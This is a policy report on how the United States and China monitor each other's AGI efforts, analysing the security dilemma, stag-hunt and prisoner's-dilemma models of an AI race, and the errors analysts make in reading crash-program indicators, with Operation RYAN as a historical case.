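# US and Chinese Monitoring of Each Other's AGI Programs, and the Security Dilemma It Creates

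## What the two governments watch, and the terms needed

The United States and China monitor each other's work in artificial intelligence (AI). Officials and analysts on both sides read the other's plans, count its chips and data centers where they can, and study its leaders' speeches. Much of this is routine for two large powers that trade with each other and also prepare for possible war. But the most serious suspicion on each side is that the other government is trying to be the first to build AI as capable as a human being.

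The evidence for such a drive is mostly indirect. A government might build data centers because it wants to win a race, because it is afraid of losing one, or because it just wants a big software industry. An analyst who mistakes one motive for another may recommend countermeasures that give the rival's analysts a new reason to worry.

### The terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed definition, and some set a much higher bar than others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance at least equal to that of the most competent humans. The U.S.-China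 Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a still higher bar in its 2024 annual report, where AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task," according to MeriTalk.

These differences matter to anyone watching a rival, because a laboratory whose models do most office work tolerably well has arguably built AGI by CNAS's definition but is not close by the Commission's. Experts also disagree about when to expect AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much earlier, and a few people think AGI is already here.

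Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word has recently become ambiguous, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese State Council's statement called an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders agreed on the new term, but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence". An American official who talks about beating China in SI may therefore mean only better chatbots, and anyone in Beijing who searches American speeches for "superintelligence"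 will find the word often.

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China, trains the most capable AI models of its day. Compute is the computing power this training uses, which in practice means advanced chips running in data centers. Analysts give compute a lot of attention partly because it is physical. Chips have to be made and shipped, and a large data center needs a site and a power supply, all of which are easier to observe than a new idea for training a model.

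A crash program is a concentrated, state-directed effort to reach one capability fast. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 the Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Commission can only make recommendations, so this is not evidence that such a program exists, though a foreign reader could reasonably take note of it. An indicator is an observable event that analysts treat as evidence of a rival's hidden capability or intention, such as a very large chip order or a group of researchers who abruptly stop publishing.

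The last term is the security dilemma, a situation in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, or appear to. The same thing can happen between neighbors. After a burglary down the street, a man buys a large dog. The woman next door has never thought of robbing anyone, but she has small children and only a low hedge between them and the dog, so she puts up a high fence with a camera on it. The man sees the camera pointing at his yard and wonders what she is planning, although she, like him, only wanted to be safe.

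### Who does the watching

US intelligence agencies do the least public part of the American monitoring, but some of what they learn is published indirectly. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025), the commission's members received both classified and public briefings from the military and the intelligence agencies, and they use what they learn in their public annual report where they can. Readers of that report therefore can't always trace its claims about China to public sources.

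Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security, and its interests have broadened as that trade has grown. One of its research papers, *Two Loops* (2026), examines Chinese "open" models, which anyone may download and run, and the data that Chinese factories produce when they use AI. It warns that American limits on training compute could succeed and still leave China with AI advantages rooted in its industry. Some of those who monitor China's AI therefore worry about something much closer to an ordinary industrial lead than to AGI.

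Outside the official bodies, think tanks such as CNAS, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations also study these programs. People move between think tanks and government, so outside analysts and officials are less separate than they appear. The press reports the think tanks' findings to the public and does some investigating of its own.

The Chinese side is harder to describe from outside. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, does not publish its assessments of American AI, and neither do the Communist Party bodies that set policy. Foreigners can read only statements from ministry spokesmen, state media and university institutes. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who told the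 Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Republican losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was more guarded in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, warning that anti-China feeling might revive in Washington. Both men were interpreting American politics from outside, as American analysts do with Chinese politics. Outsiders don't know how closely such scholars' public remarks match what the party leadership reads in private, which limits what American analysts can learn from them.

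### What they look at

Each government looks first at the other's published plans and budgets, which are the easiest evidence to get. They show what a government would like to happen, and sometimes what it has paid for. Each also watches the other's data centers, chip purchases, military contracts with AI firms, and leaders' speeches. Analysts may also treat silence as a sign that the other side has something to hide.

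The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms may buy under license is the H200, a second-tier product. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remarked in November 2026 on a "paucity of orders" for it from China. He concluded that the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind." The first claim fits what Chinese companies say. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next flagship model on in-house chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. But the low orders don't show that China is years behind, because a country might stop ordering the H200 whether its own chips were poor or good. As Chinese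 labs switch to domestic hardware, American officials can no longer learn much about how much compute China has from an American company's sales.

Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same evidence and each believe that it is ahead. CNAS wants Washington to develop "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI", together with performance thresholds for the leading systems, which suggests that Washington does not yet have a good way to track those inputs.

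### The belief that the first state to AGI keeps its lead

A government that underestimates a rival's tank production can usually build more tanks the year after. The fear about AGI is that a government that fell behind would have no chance to catch up. AI systems already help engineer new AI systems. Once they are good enough at it, the argument goes, each generation would speed up work on the next in a process called an intelligence explosion, and a state that entered this process a few months early would come out with an enormous lead. It would then use that lead to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defense. The rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone, and nobody would be able to challenge the leading state.

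Rendall and colleagues cite writers including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for the claim that reaching superintelligence first could bring global dominance. Politicians make a shorter version of the claim, such as Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Commission wanted the United States to be first to AGI (Axios, 2025). Its 2025 report made a similar claim about leadership in quantum computing "(and artificial intelligence)", which it expected to bring control over the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Neither Trump's slogan nor the report's claim about quantum computing and AI describes an intelligence explosion. People can believe that winning matters enormously without having a clear idea of how the winner would stay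 ahead.

Whether China's leaders share the belief is widely disputed. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not, and might never be, the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley.

CNAS also doubts the belief itself. Its August 2026 report assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what a state would gain from it. The state would gain nothing automatically. It would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them, and this could sometimes prove unworkable. The report proposes five mechanisms by which AGI might shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political after-effects. Loss of control would clearly not benefit the state that reaches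 AGI first. AGI might also arrive gradually, with no observable moment of arrival, which would make it hard to say who had won or when.

Other doubters dispute individual steps of the argument. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite several people, including the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, for the view that spies could make any lead short-lived. Sceptics of rapid change note that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and manufacturing, which are slow.

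The doubters seem to have the better case that dominance would not follow automatically from reaching AGI first, since the argument that it would needs several uncertain steps in a row to go right. But they have not shown that it couldn't happen, and some of them hedge. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a latecomer can catch up. It also advises officials to rehearse the circumstances in which Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, and the means it might use, which would be worth doing only if the lead might matter a great deal.

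The danger of misreading depends on what leaders believe. If they think second place is permanent, even a modest suspicion of a crash program in the other country looks like a reason to act now, because waiting for better evidence could mean waiting too long. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Disbelief in superintelligence offers some protection, but it will weaken if AI keeps improving.

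### Where relations stand at the end of 2026

The two presidents have warm relations, but relations are bad almost everywhere that chips are involved. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their governments held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and scheduled another round of talks for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent, who leads the American side, told The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding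 between our two systems". In an interview after Shenzhen, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and he called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and data centers anywhere in the world need them to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Chinese officials threatened countermeasures. On December 4 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against a "technological iron curtain", and Gulf News reported that Beijing had proposed export controls on certain Chinese AI tools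 capable of hacking. The two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He sees this as a difficulty that no summit is likely to remove.

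## How a defensive move can give a rival reason to race

The trouble between the man with the dog and the woman with the fence resembles what scholars of war call the security dilemma. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950 and attributed the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them. A year later the historian Herbert Butterfield added a psychological explanation. He argued that a statesman feels his own fear vividly but cannot feel his rival's fear of him. Because the statesman knows he means no harm, he assumes everyone else knows it too, and concludes that a neighbor who arms against him must have hostile intentions.

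Calm calculation can also lead planners into such a contest. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, a British officer, considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) reprints his ranking of the outcomes. If Britain alone built, it would gain a "considerable defensive advantage." If Russia alone built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would be no worse off than before. Nicholson therefore leaned toward building. He treated a railway to the same place as defensive or offensive depending on which country built it. He also left out the possibility that neither would build, which, as Jervis notes, strongly biased the analysis.

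### Spirals and deterrence

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two models of conflict. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but each one's precautions frighten the other. Threats make matters worse, while a concession may calm the other side. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so a concession invites another demand and a firm threat may prevent a war. People tend to think of 1914 if they favor the spiral model and of Hitler if they favor the deterrence model.

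The two models recommend opposite policies, and a government can choose between them only if it knows what its rival wants. An American official who thinks China's leaders want AGI in order to dominate can sensibly want to outbuild China in AI, because if he is right, American restraint would make it easier for them. The spiral model doesn't require anyone to be foolish either. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), calls the security dilemma the model's "rational foundation."

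In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offense-defense balance, or whether it is easier to attack or to defend. When defense is easier, a state can make itself safe without putting its neighbor in much danger. The second is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive activity from offensive, or civilian from military. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and a state that buys offensive ones reveals its aggressive intent.

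Together the two variables produce four possible worlds. The most dangerous is the one where attack is easier than defense and preparations for the two look the same. The safest is the one where defense is easier and the preparations look different. If attack is easier but the preparations look different, states at least get a warning. If defense is easier but the preparations look the same, states will misjudge each other, but their mistakes will be less dangerous.

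States have disagreed about whether even fortifications, which can't move, are offensive or defensive. Between the world wars, the United States refused to discuss limits on its defenses in Hawaii, arguing that they posed no threat to Japan. But a fortified naval base far from home can also give a fleet what it needs to attack. In 1932, the Germans claimed that France's forts were offensive.

### Why AI is hard to read

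AI is much harder than a fort to recognize as defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair them and also break into other people's computers. The chips that train a model for banks and hospitals could also train one for an air force, and both may well use the same model.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and when little else in the army or the economy depends on it, because inspectors can then check it without seeing many secrets. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail.

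Katzke and Futerman make an exception for a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the very largest data centers, filled with identifiable AI chips, and no economy would depend on it until it was finished. But a huge data center isn't enough to identify such a project, because technology companies openly say that they are trying to build AGI, and they train their ordinary commercial models in the largest data centers they can get. A satellite photograph can show that the data center exists, but not whether the next model trained there will be a better office assistant or a superintelligence, and the people who work there may not know either. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to manage with much less computing power.

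It is unsettled whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could favor attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons. They add that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that its enemy had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. But AI also improves cyber defense. If attackers gain the advantage, the United States and China will be in the worst of the four worlds.

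### A worked example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

A state does slightly worse by racing alone than if both states hold back, because it spends heavily, neglects safety and may build something it can't control. It does worst if it holds back while its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave to catch a hare.

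Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Holding back is worth 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p, which is 4 − 4p. Racing is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, which is 3 − p. Racing is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, which is true when p is greater than one third.

Suppose that the first state is afraid of spies and moves its best laboratory onto a military base. Its rival's analysts had put the chance that the first state would race at 25%. At that level, holding back was worth 3 to their government and racing 2.75, so it preferred to hold back. The move looks suspicious, so the analysts raise their estimate to 40%. Nothing else has changed, but racing is now worth 2.6 and holding back only 2.4. The rival starts to race, and the first state notices and does the same. Neither government wanted this outcome, in which each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

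A state gives up 4 − 3 = 1 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 − 0 = 2 by holding back against a rival that races. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 1/(1 + 2). A leader who believes that second place in AGI is permanent will put the bottom payoff far below 0. If he puts it at −7, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), and a 10% suspicion that the rival is racing is enough to make him race.

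The result changes if racing alone is worth 5, more than mutual restraint. The expected payoff from racing is then 5 − 3p, which is greater than 4 − 4p for every value of p from 0 to 1, so the state should race whatever it expects the rival to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Better intelligence or a sincere promise wouldn't help, since neither changes the payoffs. Somebody would have to change them, for instance by punishing whoever races.

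The two games roughly match Jervis's two models. A rival that values racing alone at 3 wants safety, and reassurance can work on it. If it values racing alone at 5, it will take advantage of restraint. One such state is enough to cause a race that leaves both worse off, because the other has to race too once it knows its rival's type. Two states that want safety can also end up in this race if each thinks it more than one third likely that the other would exploit restraint.

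### The published models

Several authors have modeled the AGI race this way. They disagree about which game it is, mostly because they differ on how bad winning would be.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, starting from premises borrowed from people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. From this they derive three dangers of racing. The rival might attack before the project was finished. The racing state might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

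The danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe is itself a security dilemma. If the leading state guards its project badly, its rival can steal the work and keep up. If it guards the project well, the rival may see force as its only option, even though guarding a project is almost purely defensive. Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid the danger of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they might still win.

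Beliefs about a rival can outweigh the fear of a catastrophe. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, but it would stop if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

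Their result depends on the assumption that states want to survive and don't especially want to dominate. Such a state has little to gain from winning, so even a modest danger makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. A state that put a high value on dominance might accept the danger. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," and they point out that this would give China and Russia good reason to worry.

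They go on to say that verification of a treaty needn't be perfect, because the worse a mutual race is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust a state needs. The conclusion seems right, but the gap between the two isn't quite the right measure. A catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the people who held back, so fear of it gives nobody a reason to stay out of a race that has already begun. It encourages restraint only by making it less attractive to race alone. In the worked example, taking 1 off every outcome in which anybody races raises the doubt a state can tolerate from a third to a half.

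A model from RAND, the American research organization where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has a shared cost of exactly this kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, and the other country receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first is x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between the great powers. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

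(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's gain from speeding up, which is the increase in its chance of coming first multiplied by the advantage of being first. When c is larger than this gain, the race becomes a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and a country's best choice again depends on what it believes its rival will do. It does better to accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is greater than 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

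If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, speeding up gains a country 2. When c is 1, both countries race whatever they believe about each other, but when c is 3, as in the worked example, each races only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to race. The report's title is therefore more definite than its result, which depends on c. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate c, and anyone who thinks it is large can use their model to argue for restraint.

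The result depends mainly on the assumption that the danger from racing, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore has nothing further to lose by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If the added danger outweighed what the second country gained by racing, that country would do better to stay out, and expecting its rival to race would give it a reason for restraint.

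They also let the game run for many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, each country earns ordinary returns from its AI industry. The net gain from racing is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Restraint is stable if this gain, multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in the current round, is smaller than the additional ordinary return from going slowly. With the figures above and a c of 1, the net gain is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the odds are 1 to 9, and an additional return of just over 0.11 is enough to sustain restraint. At a 50% chance, the additional return must be more than 1. So in the prisoner's dilemma case, a belief that AGI is close makes restraint harder to sustain, even if neither country has learned anything new about the other.

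Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each country sabotages the other. He then adds the "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can sometimes sustain cooperation. Root's results improve only in his last model, which includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In his analysis too, the shared danger gives the two countries much more reason to stop.

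*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds in part to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. On that view, nobody can retaliate once a rival has succeeded, and deterrence works only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

In the essay's model, neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If the winner loses control, both sides lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out. Building alone beats mutual restraint as long as the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). If D equals W, that threshold is 50%, as Ash supposed. It falls to 10% if D is nine times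 W, and to 1% if D is 99 times W. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds.

This is a good answer to Ash, but even in a stag hunt, a small chance that the rival will race can be reason enough to race. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that the chance of losing control is 11%, just over the crossover. On the essay's payoffs, a state should still race if it thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that its rival will. At a 20% chance of losing control, that threshold rises to about 56%. The author is right that the badness of losing never turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make trust harder. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the 56% threshold drops to about 38%.

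The essay's author thinks that many of the people in charge already fear AI enough for the game to be a stag hunt. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned "loss of control" in a speech. But Amodei and Musk run companies, and Xi's remark doesn't show how likely he thinks it is. One reader added that winning could be worth far more to a leader personally than the model allows, if superintelligence could keep him from dying of old age.

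A trust dilemma also requires both governments to fear losing control at the same time. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, which they list as a limitation of their model. Suppose Washington puts the chance of losing control at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%, with doom again nine times as bad as winning is good. Beijing is then in a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. If Washington knows this, it will race too, despite its fears. The same holds with the roles reversed. The trust dilemma seems the better model of a race to superintelligence between governments that both take loss of control seriously, but there isn't much public evidence that either does. The prisoner's dilemma may better fit a race to more modest AI, where the prize is mainly economic.

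In "Racing Toward Clarity," a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that racing would be good for stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her to support the idea that AGI might be less prone than people to the biases that make governments misjudge each other. That may be so, but the two governments would first have to get through the race with the judgment they have now.

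### Restraint that a racing state would not imitate

If a trust dilemma depends on what each state believes about the other, a state that prefers restraint will want to prove it. Saying so doesn't help much, because a state that intended to race would say the same thing. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a costly signal might help, meaning a gesture that only a trustworthy state would be willing to make.

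A gesture of restraint isn't convincing just because it requires a sacrifice. In the worked example, a peaceful state that persuades its rival to hold back gets 4 instead of 2, so it would give up as much as 2 to make a convincing gesture. A state that prefers to race alone would get 5 instead of 2 by misleading its rival, so it would give up as much as 3. Any gesture that requires the same sacrifice from both kinds of state is therefore worth more to the one that plans to race. A useful signal has to require a much larger sacrifice from that state, and the simplest way to ensure this is to choose a gesture that damages its ability to race.

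By this test, a speech about human control of AI or a voluntary safety code is weak evidence that a state is not racing. So is a cut in orders for foreign chips, because a racing state could make the same cut as soon as its own chips were good enough. Releasing a model for anyone to download is somewhat better evidence, since it gives away part of a lead, but a racing state could release its second-best model and keep the best one. A racing state would be much less willing to dismantle its largest training cluster, hand over a large share of its advanced chips, or let foreign inspectors see what it was training. The discussion of confidence-building measures covers the problems with inspection.

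The signals a racing state wouldn't copy are also dangerous for a peaceful state to send. A country that gives up its chips and is wrong about its rival gets the 0 in the table. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense look different and neither has the advantage. He illustrates this with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies. Khrushchev cut the Soviet army heavily in the 1950s while relying more on nuclear weapons, so American officials didn't have to take the cuts as a sign of peaceful intent. If a government closed some of its AI data centers today, its rival might likewise suspect that it had found a more efficient way to train models.

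In Kydd's theory, a state can start with a limited concession, see whether the rival returns it, and risk more the next time. A government that expects AGI within two years may feel that it has no time for such gradual steps.

A state can also reduce the risk of trusting its rival without needing the rival's agreement. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues for restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that hardened its computer networks and protected its nuclear forces well enough to tolerate second place would raise its payoff from holding back while its rival races. If that payoff rose from 0 to 1, the country could hold back unless it thought its rival was more likely than not to race.

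## How indicators of a crash program mislead

In the worked example, a rival moved a laboratory onto a military base, and analysts raised their estimate of the chance that it would race from 25% to 40%. This revision was correct only if racing states make such a move twice as often as states that are holding back. If a state that is holding back but fears spies would be just as likely to make it, the estimate should have stayed at 25%, and neither side would have raced.

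### From indicator to estimate

An analyst starts with a prior belief, the probability he assigns to a crash program before he sees new evidence. When he observes an indicator, he estimates how much more likely it would be if the rival had a crash program than if it had an ordinary industrial policy. He multiplies his prior odds by this likelihood ratio to get his updated odds.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that the rival country is running a crash program, or odds of 1 to 9. He then learns that companies there are building several enormous data centers, have ordered far more AI chips than last year, and have signed contracts for new power stations. He judges each of these twice as likely under a crash program as under ordinary industrial policy. So he doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 9, and reports a 47% chance of a crash program.

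But a data center needs chips and electricity whatever its owner plans to do with it. Once the analyst knows about the data centers, he should expect the chip orders and power contracts, so he learns almost nothing new from them about the government's intentions. If all three indicators result from one data-center boom, he should double the odds only once. That gives him odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%.

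| Indicators seen | Estimate if they are independent | Estimate if they share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 18% | 18% |
| Two | 31% | 18% |
| Three | 47% | 18% |

Only the 47% estimate is above the one-third threshold for racing in the worked example. If the government treats a crash program as racing, it will race only if it relies on the analyst who counts the boom three times. Both analysts started from the same belief and saw the same facts, so the counting error alone would cause the decision to race.

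Most cases fall between the two columns. For example, if the power contracts were larger than the known data centers require, they would add a little evidence. The analyst has to estimate how probable each new indicator is given everything already counted, which is harder than working through a checklist.

Counting indicators carefully won't always reassure an analyst. One who starts at a 20% probability of a crash program reaches the one-third threshold after the odds double once. One strong indicator can also matter more than several weak ones. If a government put all its leading AI researchers under the command of one general, an analyst might judge this five times as likely with a crash program as without one, which would raise his estimate from 10% to 36%.

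### Other errors

Analysts can also go wrong by ignoring the base rate, or how common crash programs are. Suppose a country has 200 AI institutes, two of which host a secret AGI project. A screening method that catches both and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest will flag about ten institutes that have no such project, so a flagged institute has only about a one-in-six chance of hosting one.

Nobody has a good base rate for national crash programs. An analyst who compares China or the United States with the many countries that have published AI strategies will start with a low probability, while one who compares them with great powers that thought a decisive weapon was within reach will start much higher. The second comparison isn't obviously worse. If an analyst starts at 1%, even three independent indicators that each double the odds raise the probability only to about 7%, so people who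 disagree about the comparison can read the same reports for years and still disagree.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks as the analyst does. An American analyst who has spent years among people who want to build AGI may see a huge Chinese data center and assume it is for AGI, because the people he knows would use it for that. It may not occur to him that a provincial official wanted a big construction project. He then underestimates how often such data centers would be built without a crash program, and so treats this one as stronger evidence of a crash program than it is.

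Analysts overestimate the chance of a crash program when they count the indicators they find and ignore the ones they looked for and didn't find. Suppose that huge data centers appear in 80% of crash programs and 40% of ordinary industrial policies. Finding one doubles the odds of a crash program. Looking properly and finding none should divide the odds by three, because 20% of crash programs and 60% of ordinary policies would lack one. An analyst who starts at 10%, sees two independent indicators of this strength and finds that a third is missing should end at about 13%. If he counts only the indicators he finds, he will report 31%. A longer list of indicators makes this error worse, because at least one of them will be present at any given time.

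Intelligence collectors can also report indicators that never occurred. Suppose a consular officer in Shenzhen has superiors who want news of China's secret AGI project every two weeks. When he has nothing to report, he passes on a rumor that a laboratory has cancelled its staff's vacations, so that he won't look lazy. He would have sent something similar whether or not the project existed, so the report's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the project exists. But readers in Washington may not know why he sent it.

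Secrecy is the most tempting indicator of a crash program. A laboratory that stops publishing its methods might have joined a hidden state project, but AI companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, such as keeping their methods from competitors. Secrecy is evidence of a crash program only to the extent that it is more common in crash programs than elsewhere. An analyst who counts secrecy as evidence for a crash program has to count openness as evidence against one. If the analyst treats open research as a cover instead, nothing the laboratory publishes or withholds can lower the analyst's estimate.

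### Operation RYAN

Intelligence officers made most of these errors in Operation RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a Soviet search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It is the best documented case of a list of warning signs increasing the fear that prompted it.

*A Cold War Conundrum*, by the CIA historian Ben Fischer (1997), reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program in early 1981 to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That spring its head, Yuri Andropov, told his officers in two secret speeches that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that he had no evidence of any such intention. Fischer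 traces part of the fear to 1941, when Hitler's invasion caught the Soviet Union by surprise. Andropov's order also implied that he would mind a missed attack more than a false alarm, which gave his officers a strong reason to report too much.

In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They had to report on some subjects at least every two weeks. The Archive judges that many of these indicators would have been very poor signs of an attack, though a few, such as activity at missile depots, might have been good ones.

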